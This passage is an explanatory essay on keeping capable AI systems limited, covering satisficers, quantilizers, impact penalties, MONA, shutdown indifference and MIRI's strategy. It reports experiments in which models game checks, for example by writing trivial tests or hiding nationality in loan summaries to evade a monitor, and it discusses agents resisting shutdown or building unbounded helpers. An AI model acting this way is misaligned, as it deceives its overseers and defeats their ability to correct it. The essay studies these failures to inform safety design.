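| 1st | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| 2nd | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.00015 |
| 3rd | 0.000125 | 0.000125 | 0.000025 |
| 4th | 0.0000625 | 0.0000625 | −0.0000375 |

After ten extra buckets, the chance that the cauldron isn't full is below one in a million. But each further bucket still slightly raises the expected score, so if pouring has no penalty, the broom never has a reason to stop. Soares concludes that the goal looked like a task but became open-ended because the broom was maximising its *expected* score.

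The deadline gives the broom no reason to pour in the afternoon, but it doesn't limit how much the broom does before then. A broom that can enchant other brooms could do an enormous amount in one morning. Arbital's *Mild optimization* states the general condition in terms of energy. If there is always a better plan that uses one more erg (a tiny unit of energy), a maximiser has a reason to use up all the energy in the universe.

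### Charging for each bucket

A person would stop pouring much sooner, because a doubt of one in a thousand isn't worth another trip to the well. A designer could imitate this by subtracting a penalty for each bucket. The last column of the table uses a penalty of 0.0001. Each of the first three buckets gains more than that, but the fourth gains less, so the broom stops after three.

With a penalty of 0.0001 per bucket, the broom should carry another bucket only if doing so reduces the chance of failure by more than one in ten thousand. This is sensible as long as the broom can only carry buckets. If it has more options, the designer has to work out a penalty for everything else it might do.

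Suppose the broom could also cast a spell that creates a crew of helpers, and the spell takes as much effort as one bucket. The helpers would remove nearly all the doubt, for a gain of almost 0.001 and an effort penalty of 0.0001, which leaves about 0.0009. Three buckets gain 0.000875 and carry a penalty of 0.0003, which leaves 0.000575. The broom will cast the spell unless the designer also penalizes it for the helpers' work.

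It isn't obvious how far such penalties should extend. An AI that installs a thermostat has arranged for the temperature somewhere to be regulated, and one question raised on Arbital is whether this should count as additional optimisation. If it doesn't, an AI could set up many other processes without being penalised for them.

The right penalty on effort also changes as the system becomes more capable. If the broom became ten times as efficient, so that the penalty per bucket fell to 0.00001, it would pour six extra buckets instead of three. That is still harmless, but a lower penalty can also make much larger projects worthwhile to the system. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, an article on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to people who say they have no vast ambitions. Many of them might still consider wiping out malaria if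 a reliable genie offered to do it for them.

Finally, effort is a poor measure of harm. Opening a sluice gate might take less effort than carrying a bucket, but it could flood the whole workshop.

### Accepting any plan that is good enough

A satisficer avoids the endless pouring in a different way. Suppose the broom accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. Filling the cauldron in the ordinary way gives 0.999, so the broom can do that and stop. A plan that gives 0.9999 is no better by this rule, because both plans pass, so the broom has no reason to put more effort into finding or carrying out a higher-scoring plan. Arbital therefore counts this as a task, but qualifies the claim with "we think".

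The threshold has to apply to the *expected* score. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* illustrates this with an agent that gets one point per paperclip and has a target of 9. It meets this target once it is 90% sure of having made ten paperclips, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. A maximiser whose score is capped at some number of paperclips would keep counting them to become more certain that they were all there. The broom's original score has the same weakness, because the broom still maximises its expected score even though the score is capped at 1.

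A threshold also sets only a minimum. Flooding the workshop gives an expected utility well above 0.95, so it passes, and the satisficer has no reason to prefer the ordinary plan. Its choice depends on how it searches. If it considers simple plans first and takes the first one that passes, it will probably fill the cauldron. But if its search returns the highest-scoring plan it can find, it will behave like a maximiser. Arbital points out that a designer might cause this by accident, because at many steps taking the best option is as easy as taking a random good one.

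A satisficer may also find that building a maximiser to do the job passes its threshold. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* compares this to a very lazy person who gets the chance to create a hard-working servant and so avoid work for the rest of her life. A satisficer is reflectively consistent, because it approves of its own way of choosing, but it isn't reflectively *stable*, because it approves of other ways too.

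This is a good reason not to rely on satisficing alone, but it doesn't show that satisficers tend to build maximisers. The threshold rule doesn't favour building a maximiser over a simpler plan. A satisficer would be more likely to build one if doing so were easy and the ordinary plan were difficult.

A goal can also set an exact value instead of a minimum. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* studies algorithms that aim to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target. With a target of 0.95, the broom would have to reject any plan with an expected score of 0.9999. This removes the reward for being too certain, but doesn't by itself prevent extreme plans. A broom that did nothing 5% of the time and otherwise flooded the workshop would have an expected score of almost exactly 0.95.

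### What a bounded goal leaves out

The broom's score depends only on whether the cauldron is full. Mickey also cares about the furniture and the people in the workshop, and he would much rather leave the cauldron empty than have an assistant die. These omissions would hardly matter if the broom could only leave the cauldron full or empty, but they become serious when it has more options, because some of those options fill the cauldron and also do terrible damage.

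The score also doesn't depend on anything that happens after 1 pm. The broom could divert a river through the workshop, fill the cauldron on time and leave the river running. Arbital observes that this goal would even allow the broom to destroy the world in the afternoon. The broom would have no reason to do so, but a plan with that result wouldn't score any lower.

The goal also allows excess effort, since a satisficer may accept a plan that uses a thousand buckets where ten would do. Researchers treat these gaps as separate problems and have proposed a different remedy for each, such as impact penalties for side effects and quantilizers for excessive optimisation.

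A bounded goal still makes the other safety measures more useful. Suppose a rule against large side effects has a small loophole. A maximiser has a reason to look for the loophole if using it would raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999, but a satisficer that has already found an acceptable plan does not.

### Parts that never finish

An AI can have a bounded overall goal and still contain a part that never finishes its work. Soares gives the example of a part that optimises the system's memory usage.

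Suppose the broom contains a housekeeping program whose goal is to make memory use as efficient as possible. Like "make as many paperclips as possible", this goal is open-ended, because there is nearly always something left to improve. At first the program might delete old files, which is harmless. A more resourceful program might move the broom's data onto other people's computers, or delete the records that show when the cauldron is full. The broom's threshold of 0.95 doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't apply to the housekeeping program's goal. The designer would need to give that program a bounded goal too, such as keeping memory use below 8 gigabytes.

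Soares warns that a system's overall goal may not matter if designers don't understand the system well enough to know whether any of its parts are "resourceful open-ended optimizers". Resourcefulness matters because a program that can only rearrange the memory of one computer can optimise very hard without causing much trouble, just as a chess engine can when it searches for good moves. Designers can therefore rule out such optimisers more easily in a system whose parts people designed and kept separate. This is much harder in a neural network, where training may produce an optimiser that nobody intended.

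The same problem arises when one system has several goals, because a single open-ended goal among a hundred bounded ones would make the AI open-ended overall. *Can the AI be satisfied*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses the example of oxygen. Divers will fight for it when they run short, but people with enough air don't spend their lives collecting canisters. Most people also want the world to be better, and that wish has no natural limit, so someone with both wishes will always want more of something.

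This is true of a system that maximises the total score of all its goals, unless one of the goals counts against gathering resources. It isn't true of a satisficer with a threshold for the total, because the open-ended goal would give it no reason to look for a better plan once it had one that met the threshold.

### What "task-directed" doesn't mean

The term "task AI" has misled even people who know the field. A commenter on Arbital complains that newcomers naturally take it to mean a system that isn't autonomous, or confuse it with Karnofsky's "tool AI". The intended meaning was apparently an "optionally autonomous satisficing agent".

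Autonomy is how much a system does without asking anyone. A space probe that photographs a distant planet may work for years with little help from Earth, but its task is over when it has sent back the pictures. A program that needs a person's approval for every share purchase has very little autonomy, but its task is still open-ended if its goal is to make as much money as possible.

Unlike Karnofsky's tools, a task-directed AI may carry out its own plans. If it is asked to paint a car, it may order the paint and spray the car itself. The two categories still overlap, because oracles are one type of task-directed AGI in Arbital's classification.

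A task-directed system doesn't have to be narrow. One of Arbital's standard examples is painting every car on Earth pink, which would require knowledge of engineering, transport, law and how to persuade car owners. A program that selects advertisements to get as many clicks as possible knows about very little, but its goal has no upper limit.

A task doesn't have to be short either. Painting all those cars would take years, but the work would have an end.

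Task-directed AI leaves people the important job of choosing the tasks. In a discussion on Arbital, one side explains that people must work out which short-term goals lead to good long-run results, and the AI then carries them out. Paul Christiano objects that people would have to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. He describes an alternative in which the AI usually predicts what instruction a person would give and only occasionally asks.

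Christiano's alternative would be less work for its users, but it would weaken the limit that tasks are supposed to provide. Even if each instruction the system predicted were a bounded task, the system could go on acting indefinitely, because it would choose its own next task whenever it finished one.

### Four requests

"Prove this theorem" is the closest of the four to a true task, because success is easy to recognise. *Relevant limited AI* describes a hypothetical oracle that can output only proofs in a formal language. A simple program checks each proof, reports 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and then discards the proof.

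Proving a theorem is hard to bound because nobody knows in advance how much effort a proof will take, or whether one exists. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, lists a "Riemann hypothesis catastrophe" as an example of an AI that turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal. A satisficer could cause the same catastrophe. Suppose a day's work on one computer gives a 40% chance of finding a proof, while taking over every computer in the country gives a 96% chance. A satisficer that requires at least a 95% chance of success would accept only the second plan.

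A threshold limits effort only if a modest plan can reach it. For a hard problem, the user has to limit the effort directly and allow the system to fail, as in "Search for a proof on this computer for one day, then report what you found."

"Keep this server running" has no end, so it isn't a task as it stands. *Can the AI be satisfied* describes an AI that paints a car red and then builds defences so that nobody can ever paint it blue. An AI that has to protect a server forever has the same reason to build defences, and to stop people from switching the server off. The request needs an end date and some permitted downtime. "Keep the server running for 99.9% of June" allows about 43 minutes of downtime, and people can decide later whether to give the same instruction for July.

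The task "cure this patient" is limited to one person, but how long it lasts depends on what "cure" means. If the disease must never return, the work lasts for the rest of the patient's life. If a negative test after six months is enough, the work can end then. Even so, a maximiser might keep testing and treating the patient to remove any remaining doubt, even though the extra treatment would harm her.

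Side effects are the greater problem here. A drug that removed a tumour but destroyed the patient's kidneys would technically meet the goal. According to Arbital, explaining "cure cancer" to an AI in a way that rules out such results would probably be difficult, but might still be simpler than describing everything that people value.

The result of "Win this contract" depends on other people, even though the task seems bounded because the client will decide by a certain date and a company can win only once. If five companies make equally good bids, an honest bid has about a 20% chance of winning, and a plan with a 95% chance would probably involve bribery or sabotage. A satisficer with a threshold of 95% would have to reject the honest plan.

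*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* notes that hunger is fairly easy to satisfy and compatible with being a good person, but almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat. A small goal can likewise lead an AI to break the rules if it has no honest way to reach it. The company could avoid this by asking for something within the AI's control, such as a bid that meets the client's requirements by Friday, and accepting that the bid may lose.

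## Methods for keeping a capable system limited

Even a well-worded task leaves a system free to choose how to do it. A company that asks for a contract bid by Friday might get one based on a rival's stolen documents. Researchers have proposed several ways to make such choices less likely without listing every bad plan in advance. These methods are meant to limit how hard a system optimises, how much it changes in the world, how far ahead it learns to plan, how strong its incentive is to stay switched on, or what it reasons about.

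### Picking at random from the good plans

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is the best-known proposal for mild optimisation, which means achieving a goal adequately without pushing its score as high as possible. According to MIRI's 2015 announcement of her paper, a quantilizer needs a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

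Suppose Mickey has records of 1,000 people filling cauldrons. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would rank the people by how likely each was to end up with a full cauldron, then copy one of the top ten at random. A maximiser would look for a plan better than any of the thousand. A satisficer might accept a plan that floods the workshop, but the quantilizer would flood it only if one of those ten did.

If D(a) is the probability of an action in the trusted distribution, the quantilizer's probability of taking it is

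Q(a) = D(a) / q if the action is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise

When several actions tie at the cut-off, Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to D.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so the expected harm can't grow by more than this factor either:

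expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of D) / q

For example, if a plan drawn from the trusted distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance. It reaches this limit only if all the disastrous plans are in the top 1%. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on harm does better at the goal.

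A quantilizer is attractive because nobody has to know which plans are disastrous. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick will very probably be fine, even though nobody has checked any of the apples. Quantilizing also addresses the worry that a satisficer might build a maximiser to do its job. If people hardly ever do this, the trusted distribution gives it a tiny probability, which the quantilizer can multiply by at most 1/q.

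The method therefore depends on the trusted distribution, and it is unclear where one would come from. A thousand records can't show that a risk is as low as one in a million. A developer would probably train a model to imitate people, and the model would make mistakes. If it gave disastrous plans a probability of one in a thousand instead of one in a million, the limit on the chance of disaster for q = 0.01 would be one in ten.

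The distribution also limits what a quantilizer can do. A quantilizer can make good human performance routine, but it can't safely do what almost no human could. Suppose that only one in a million human attempts at some research problem would succeed. To have a good chance of success, the quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million. A disaster as rare as success could then become a million times as likely, so the limit on risk would not rule it out.

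Quantilizers also become riskier when a job requires several choices. If a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes three choices in a row, a harmful combination of the three can become a million (100 × 100 × 100) times as likely. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A designer could avoid this compounding by having the system choose a whole plan at once, but would then need a trusted distribution over plans.

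Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee also fails unless the effects the score leaves out can be very bad but not very good. Suppose half of the human plans do great unmeasured harm and the other half do equally great unmeasured good. These effects cancel out on average, but the top 1% of plans might all come from the harmful half. If unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

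Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games, each with a score that only roughly matched what the designer wanted. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned forward, so an agent trained to maximise the score leaned over and fell. In another, a car that earned points for being far to the right stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. In the third, pinball, an agent could score forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want.

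The quantilizers learned from between 380 and 3,835 recorded human games, and did better than the maximisers at what the designer wanted in all three games. But they clearly beat imitation only with the hopping robot, and only when q was 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game that met the conditions of the guarantee. The experiments show that maximising a bad score is a mistake, but they give only slight evidence that quantilizing is better than copying people.

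Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that optimising less strongly would reduce a system's performance too much to be worthwhile, because it restricts all of the system's planning, including the planning that people want.

### Penalising side effects

While a quantilizer avoids plans that people would rarely choose, an impact penalty discourages plans that change the world too much, even if people often choose them. Proponents hope that "big effect" is easier to define than "bad effect", so a designer could prevent most bad effects without describing human values.

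Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed in 2019, measures effects by what the agent could do afterwards. If a robot smashes a vase, it can no longer carry out any goal that needs the vase. If it takes over a factory, it can carry out many goals that it couldn't before. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalises any action that changes how well the agent *could* achieve them:

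adjusted reward = task reward − λ × [ sum over extra goals of |Q(action) − Q(nothing)| ] / [ sum over extra goals of Q(nothing) ]

Q(action) is the total reward the agent could expect for an extra goal if it took the action now and pursued that goal from then on. Q(nothing) is the total it could expect if it did nothing now and pursued the goal afterward. The designer chooses λ, the strength of the penalty.

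Suppose there are two extra goals, and an agent that does nothing could get 10 points for each. Smashing the vase reduces one of these scores to 6. The total change is 4 out of 20, so the penalty is 0.2λ. Taking over the factory raises both scores to 15, a change of 10 out of 20, so the penalty is 0.5λ. The formula ignores the sign of the change, so it penalizes gaining power as well as losing options. This helps limit a system, since acquiring resources is one of the instrumental subgoals that make capable agents dangerous.

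Turner and his colleagues first tested the method in tiny grid worlds. With the penalty, the agent moved a box out of its way without getting it permanently stuck in a corner, and left its off-switch alone. In 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried it in SafeLife, a much more complicated game in which patterns of cells grow, move and collapse. Surprisingly, a single randomly generated extra goal was enough to prevent many of the side effects. The agents still did their tasks about as well as agents without the penalty. A random goal probably works because wrecking things interferes with almost any goal.

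The hardest part is to choose the baseline, the situation with which the designer compares the results of an action. There are three obvious candidates:

- The world as it was at the start. The agent then pays for changes that it didn't cause, so it has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. A robot in a sushi restaurant might prevent customers from eating.
- The world as it would be if the agent had never acted. This can lead the agent to cancel out the good it has done. A medical system that cures a patient who would otherwise have died could reduce its measured effect by letting her die afterwards.
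- The world as it would be if the agent did nothing at this step, as in the formula above. This removes the reason to cancel out earlier effects, because each step starts afresh. But if the agent is driving a car, "nothing" means letting go of the wheel, so a crash becomes the standard of low impact.

Comparing an action with doing nothing also runs into the five-and-ten problem.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford, pointed out a loophole in 2020. The penalty measures only what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent might build a second machine that pursues the task without limit and keeps the first agent at its old level of ability. The measured change would be small even though the real change was enormous. A weak agent in a grid world would never find this plan, but a very capable agent might.

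Critics also doubt that anyone can define impact without referring to values. Every action moves air molecules, but people don't care about that change. If the extra goals were about air molecules, breathing would count as a large impact, and if they left out people's health, poisoning would be missed. Random goals worked in SafeLife, where most of what the agent could change was worth protecting, but they probably would not work as well in a city.

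### Training one step at a time

Side effects are often accidents, but a system may also learn to deceive the people who judge its work because deception earns a higher score. This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a system scores highly in a way its designers would not want. Reward hacking is particularly hard to detect when it takes several steps that each look innocent.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to remove the incentive for such schemes. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, an action gets credit for the rewards that come after it:

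ordinary training: choose the action with the highest (reward now + expected later rewards)

MONA: choose the action with the highest (reward now + overseer's approval now)

The overseer, a person or another system, judges how useful the action seems for the rest of the job. This approval lets the agent learn to do things that help later, but only where the overseer can see why they would. If the agent uses step 1 to secretly set up a trick for step 2, the trick's success doesn't reinforce step 1.

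Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three environments that they designed to encourage multi-step hacks. Two of these used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps.

In the programming environment, the model first wrote ten tests for a Python problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. Training with MONA produced better code, despite a lower measured reward. The setting is somewhat artificial because the model was already good at such problems, so the researchers had to tell it that it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

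In the loan environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. In the made-up data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten application. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but described the same finances as a cause for concern when the teacher was English. It scored better than is possible without knowing the nationality, and almost never set off the monitor. Under MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without the nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

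An accident suggests that the monitor was not what caused the model to use the hidden code. In one run, the researchers got a sign wrong and *rewarded* the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. They think its earlier training had already made it reluctant to mention nationality openly.

The third environment was a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original team's released data for a small neural network. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of games and did the job as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, it never blocked the camera and did the job as intended in 99.9% of games.

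Perfect approval isn't available in real life, so Heath replaced it with classifiers that had learned from examples to predict good and bad behaviour. The best of these agents also never blocked the camera, but it did the job as intended in only 11.9% of games. It had only 1,536 steps of training, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has hardly learned anything won't do the job well, and it won't have learned to cheat either, so we can conclude very little from this result about whether learned approval would work.

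For MONA to work, approval must depend on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, not on the outcome. In a variation on the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the job. The hidden code came back, because summaries that secretly conveyed nationality led to better decisions and so earned more approval.

MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming environment, the model could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Designers must therefore keep the steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which may be hard with a very capable system. MONA removes a reason to scheme, but the system could still have goals it acquired in some other way, so MONA wouldn't rule out the unintended optimisers that Hubinger and colleagues described.

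Using MONA means giving up brilliant strategies that nobody understands in advance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as superb. A MONA agent would probably never learn such a move, because its overseer wouldn't approve of it. The agent could still become better than its teachers. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval correctly measures how well an expert would do from each position, a perfectly trained agent does at least as well as the expert. In 2025, they did not recommend the method for existing systems, because they thought people could still mostly detect and correct those systems' cheating. Their advice applies only while that remains true.

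### Accepting shutdown

If all else fails, people would like to be able to switch the system off. But a broom that wants a full cauldron has a reason to prevent this, since a broom that is off carries no water. Soares considers adding a suspend button to its score:

U = the cauldron score if the button is off, and the suspension score if it is on

The broom will try to keep people away from the suspend button if it expects a higher score from filling the cauldron, and will try to get someone to press the button if it expects a higher score from being suspended. It may also look for a loophole, such as suspending itself while a helper it made keeps pouring.

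The natural remedy is to make the broom indifferent, by adding a correction to the suspension score so that both cases always have the same expected score. Let p be the probability that someone presses the button, and F the expected cauldron score if nobody does. With the correction, suspension is also worth F, so the expected utility of any plan is

p × F + (1 − p) × F = F

F does not depend on the probability p, so the broom no longer gains anything by changing p, as the designer wanted. But F is also what the broom would calculate if the probability of a press were zero, so indifference makes the broom act as if it were certain that nobody would ever press the button.

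This has bad consequences even though the broom never touches the button. Suppose the button's wire has come loose, and repairing it would take enough time to lower F from 0.999 to 0.998. The broom won't repair it, even if there is a 50% chance that Mickey is about to press the button. Soares adds that such a system would also approve an update that deletes the button's code, since the code appears to do nothing, or build helpers that ignore the button.

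Soares wanted a design in which operators can switch the system between its normal goal and suspension, the system has no incentive to control which of the two is active, and it has an incentive to keep its ordinary work from accidentally damaging the switch. Indifference fails the third condition, and in 2017 he knew of no design that met all three.

Elliott Thornley, the philosopher who criticised the money-pump argument, has suggested a different approach that uses the preference gaps he defended in that criticism. He would train agents to have preferences only between "trajectories" (everything that happens until shutdown) of the same length. Such an agent prefers a four-step trajectory with three coins to a four-step trajectory with one coin. But it has no preference between a four-step trajectory and an eight-step trajectory, however many coins each contains.

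As with the violin and the camera, the agent lacks a preference between the short run and the long run but isn't exactly indifferent, so adding a coin to the long run doesn't make the agent prefer it. Thornley argues that such an agent won't give up anything to make its shutdown come later or earlier. It also cares how well it does if its run is short, whereas the indifferent broom plans as if a short run could never happen.

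In 2024, Thornley and several colleagues tested a way to train such agents. An agent moved around a small grid collecting coins before it was shut down, and could delay the shutdown by pressing a button. It played many rounds in a series. Apart from a correction that doesn't depend on what the agent chooses, the reward for each round was

λⁿ × (coins collected / most coins possible in a run of that length)

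Here λ is a number slightly below 1, and n is how often the agent has already chosen a run of that length in the series. With λ = 0.9, the fourth long run earns 0.9³, or 73%, of what the first earned for the same performance. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so its best policy is to choose between long and short runs at random and then collect as many coins as it can. The trained agents learned to do roughly this, while agents with an ordinary reward for coins nearly always chose whichever length offered more.

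The experiment shows that simple agents can learn to choose their shutdown time at random without becoming useless. It is much weaker evidence that they have no preference about when they shut down, because the training directly rewarded variety. An agent could also learn this habit in training and still resist shutdown in a situation that looks different. An agent with gaps in its preferences may also have reasons to fill them, as John Wentworth and David Lorell argued.

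The proposal also fails Soares's third condition, because an agent that won't make sacrifices to delay its shutdown won't make them to repair a broken off-switch. Helpers are another problem. Suppose an agent expects to be switched off after four steps and can build a machine that goes on collecting coins afterwards. If the agent counts those coins, building the machine makes a four-step run better, and a rule about runs of the same length doesn't forbid this. The designer would need to ensure that the agent cares only about what happens before shutdown, or that the off-switch also stops its machines.

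### Limiting what the system thinks about

In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky (2017) recommends not running a dangerous search at all, instead of running it and trying to make sure it returns a safe answer. For example, a broom that had no concept of a button or of Mickey couldn't plot to keep Mickey away from the button.

One method is to build a "behaviourist genie", a task-directed AI that doesn't model minds in any detail its designers haven't approved. A system has to predict what its operators will believe in order to deceive them, and this one couldn't. It might still design a better solar cell, but it would be bad at any task that depends on understanding people, such as negotiating a contract or interpreting a vague instruction. Its users would therefore have to specify their tasks very carefully.

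Leaving one subject out of a system with general ability is hard. Yudkowsky points out that an AGI wouldn't have separate hand-made modules for thinking about cars and planes, so nobody could simply weaken one of them. People are also hard to leave out, because they are part of the physical world. A system that predicts when the lights in an office will go off is already modelling the staff, whether or not it has a concept of a mind. Language models are an especially poor starting point for a behaviourist genie, because they learn by predicting what people write.

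In an online discussion of limited AGI, Bensinger suggested restricting a system's attention to a place instead of a subject. The system would think only about one volume of space, perhaps five cubic feet, or only about structures smaller than 10 micrometres. People might use it to build a tiny factory or better computer hardware. He thought this could rule out most large effects without anyone having to define "impact" or the system having to model people.

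Another participant objected that a system that ignores the rest of the world can still damage it. For example, such a system might release as much waste heat as a nuclear weapon while building advanced nanotechnology in a one-metre cube.

Bensinger agreed that this would be frightening if the system were as intelligent as physics allows, but he had in mind one that is only slightly superhuman. It would do a vast amount of reasoning at the level of a good engineer and only rare, short bursts at the level of a genius. People could put the cube in Antarctica or on the Moon, seal it off and watch for toxic waste. His main point was that the waste would be an accident. Nothing would have designed it to harm anyone or escape notice, so ordinary precautions would have a good chance of working. The system would also be easier to switch off, because it wouldn't be thinking about its operators or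 itself.

I find this reply fairly convincing for heat and chemicals, which engineers know how to monitor. It is less convincing for a product that people take out of the cube and use, because the system would have designed it without considering its effects on anyone.

The proposal depends on limiting what the system thinks about as well as its goals. Bensinger considered an AI that ultimately cares only about the cube, but thinks about the wider world, to be far more dangerous. Such a system might notice that people could interrupt its work, and that more computers outside the cube would help with it. It is also much closer to what developers know how to build. They can reward outputs, but Bensinger said he didn't know what research would let them control a system's thoughts in this way. The theorem about world models doesn't rule out the system he proposed, because an agent whose goals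 all lie inside the cube may not need to learn much about anything else.

### What researchers have tried on language models

MONA is the only one of these methods whose inventors first tested it on a large language model, and those tests had just two steps. Part of the idea is already common in training chatbots on human ratings, because people usually rate one reply at a time, so the model gets no credit for setting up a later one. But developers increasingly train coding agents on whether a long job succeeds, which is the kind of training MONA is meant to replace.

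Developers also use a relative of the quantilizer called "best-of-n" sampling, in which a model writes n answers to a question and a scoring program picks the best. With n = 100, no answer becomes more than 100 times as likely as before, which is the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The model that writes the answers takes the place of the trusted distribution, so the limit gives little protection if that model has learned to cheat.

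The other related method penalises a model during training for moving too far from the original model. Farquhar and colleagues object that this distance isn't directly connected to danger, since a small change can be harmful and a large one harmless. Carey adds that this mixture of imitation and optimisation can still settle on a single disastrous action, which a quantilizer can't do unless that action was already fairly likely.

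The main tests of attainable utility preservation have been in games. To apply it to an agent that sends emails and edits files, a developer would have to estimate how each action changes the agent's ability to achieve goals it isn't pursuing, and nobody can yet do this reliably. Thornley's collaborators have begun to fine-tune language models with his reward for varied run lengths. The models make choices that researchers describe in text, which is still quite different from facing a real shutdown in the middle of a job.

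Developers can come closest to limiting a system's subject matter by removing a subject from its training data. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material about dangerous biology. The models knew much less about that subject than models trained on unfiltered text, did about as well on other subjects, and were hard to retrain in dangerous biology. But they could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt, so an agent with access to a search engine could look up much of what its developers had left out.

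## The argument for building limited systems first

Every way of limiting a system has a cost. MONA gives up strategies that no overseer would approve in advance, a quantilizer can't safely do what almost no person could, and a behaviourist genie can't negotiate a contract. People who still want the first very capable systems to be limited rely on four premises:

1. A limited system is easier to align than a sovereign.
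2. A limited system can still do something important, ideally something that reduces the danger from other AI.
3. Working with limited systems teaches people what they need to know to build less limited ones.
4. Nobody builds a badly aligned sovereign in the meantime.

The argument needs all four premises. If limited systems are no easier to align, there is no reason to build them first. If they are easier to align but can't do anything important, building them only postpones the problem of aligning less limited systems. That delay helps only if people learn something in the meantime and nobody else builds the less limited systems first.

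### Reasoning back from a good future

MIRI (2017) set out a detailed version in an appeal for donations. It started from the outcome it wanted and asked at each step how that outcome was most likely to come about:

- In the long run, humanity should work out what the best future is and bring it about. Nobody can say much about that future yet, so anyone who rushes will probably make catastrophic mistakes.
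- People therefore need a stable period in which to improve their judgement and learn to align fully autonomous systems.
- Before that, somebody has to end the "acute risk period", in which whoever works out how to build AGI might destroy the world with it.
- Ending this period will probably take a new technology.
- The likeliest way to get the technology soon enough is for task-directed AGI to carry out a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks.
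- Those tasks call for a "minimal aligned AGI", which has only the abilities they require.
- The project that builds it needs a big enough lead over its rivals to spend a lot of time on safety. It also needs to know what problem each part of the system is working on.
- Developers must therefore steer early towards kinds of AI that are relatively easy to understand and align. MIRI thought most other kinds would take years of extra work to align afterwards, if anyone could do it at all.

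MIRI aimed its research at the last step, which connects the two halves of Bensinger's remark. Theory about agency would help developers recognise designs they could understand, and they would use one of those designs for the limited system.

Each step is a guess. In 2017 MIRI offered the chain only as the most plausible account of how the future might go well, and said that no existing project met its conditions. It has since moved its main effort from technical research to policy.

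*Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* reports that at least two people misread "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI", or thought that keeping a system weak was an alternative to making it reliable. "Minimal" describes the system's abilities, not the safety work. MIRI wanted developers to over-engineer the system for safety and also keep its abilities to a minimum, because each extra ability is one more thing to align and one more thing that can go wrong. The system should still work, or fail safely, if it turns out much smarter than its developers intended.

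A reader commenting on the post points out that MIRI once planned to build a sovereign directly and later switched to building a limited system first, but never explained why. The reader also wonders whether MIRI now wants three stages (a minimal aligned AGI, then a task-directed one, then a sovereign) and, if so, why three rather than two or four. The premises don't determine how many stages are best. More stages would make each increase in agency smaller and easier to study, but would also take longer, and a rival might go ahead in that time.

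### Why a smaller job might be easier

Arbital gives four reasons why a task-directed system may be easier to build safely than a sovereign:

- It can ask its users questions before and during a task. This helps only when the system notices that an instruction is ambiguous.
- It needs less power. A sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could, whereas the developers of a task-directed system could stop at the level its tasks require.
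- Its goals end, so it has less use for ever more resources.
- It needs to know less about human values, because its developers have to explain only what counts as doing this job safely.

The article suggests that the change might only turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one. In the discussion there, Yudkowsky gave a probability of more than 50% that a sovereign would be a lot harder to build. But he allowed that nearly all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do *anything* its designers specify, in which case a sovereign might be only 1% harder.

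Training may not reliably give an AI the goal its developers choose, which is a serious problem for the argument. If it can't, choosing a small goal gains them little.

### Whether human values are the easier target

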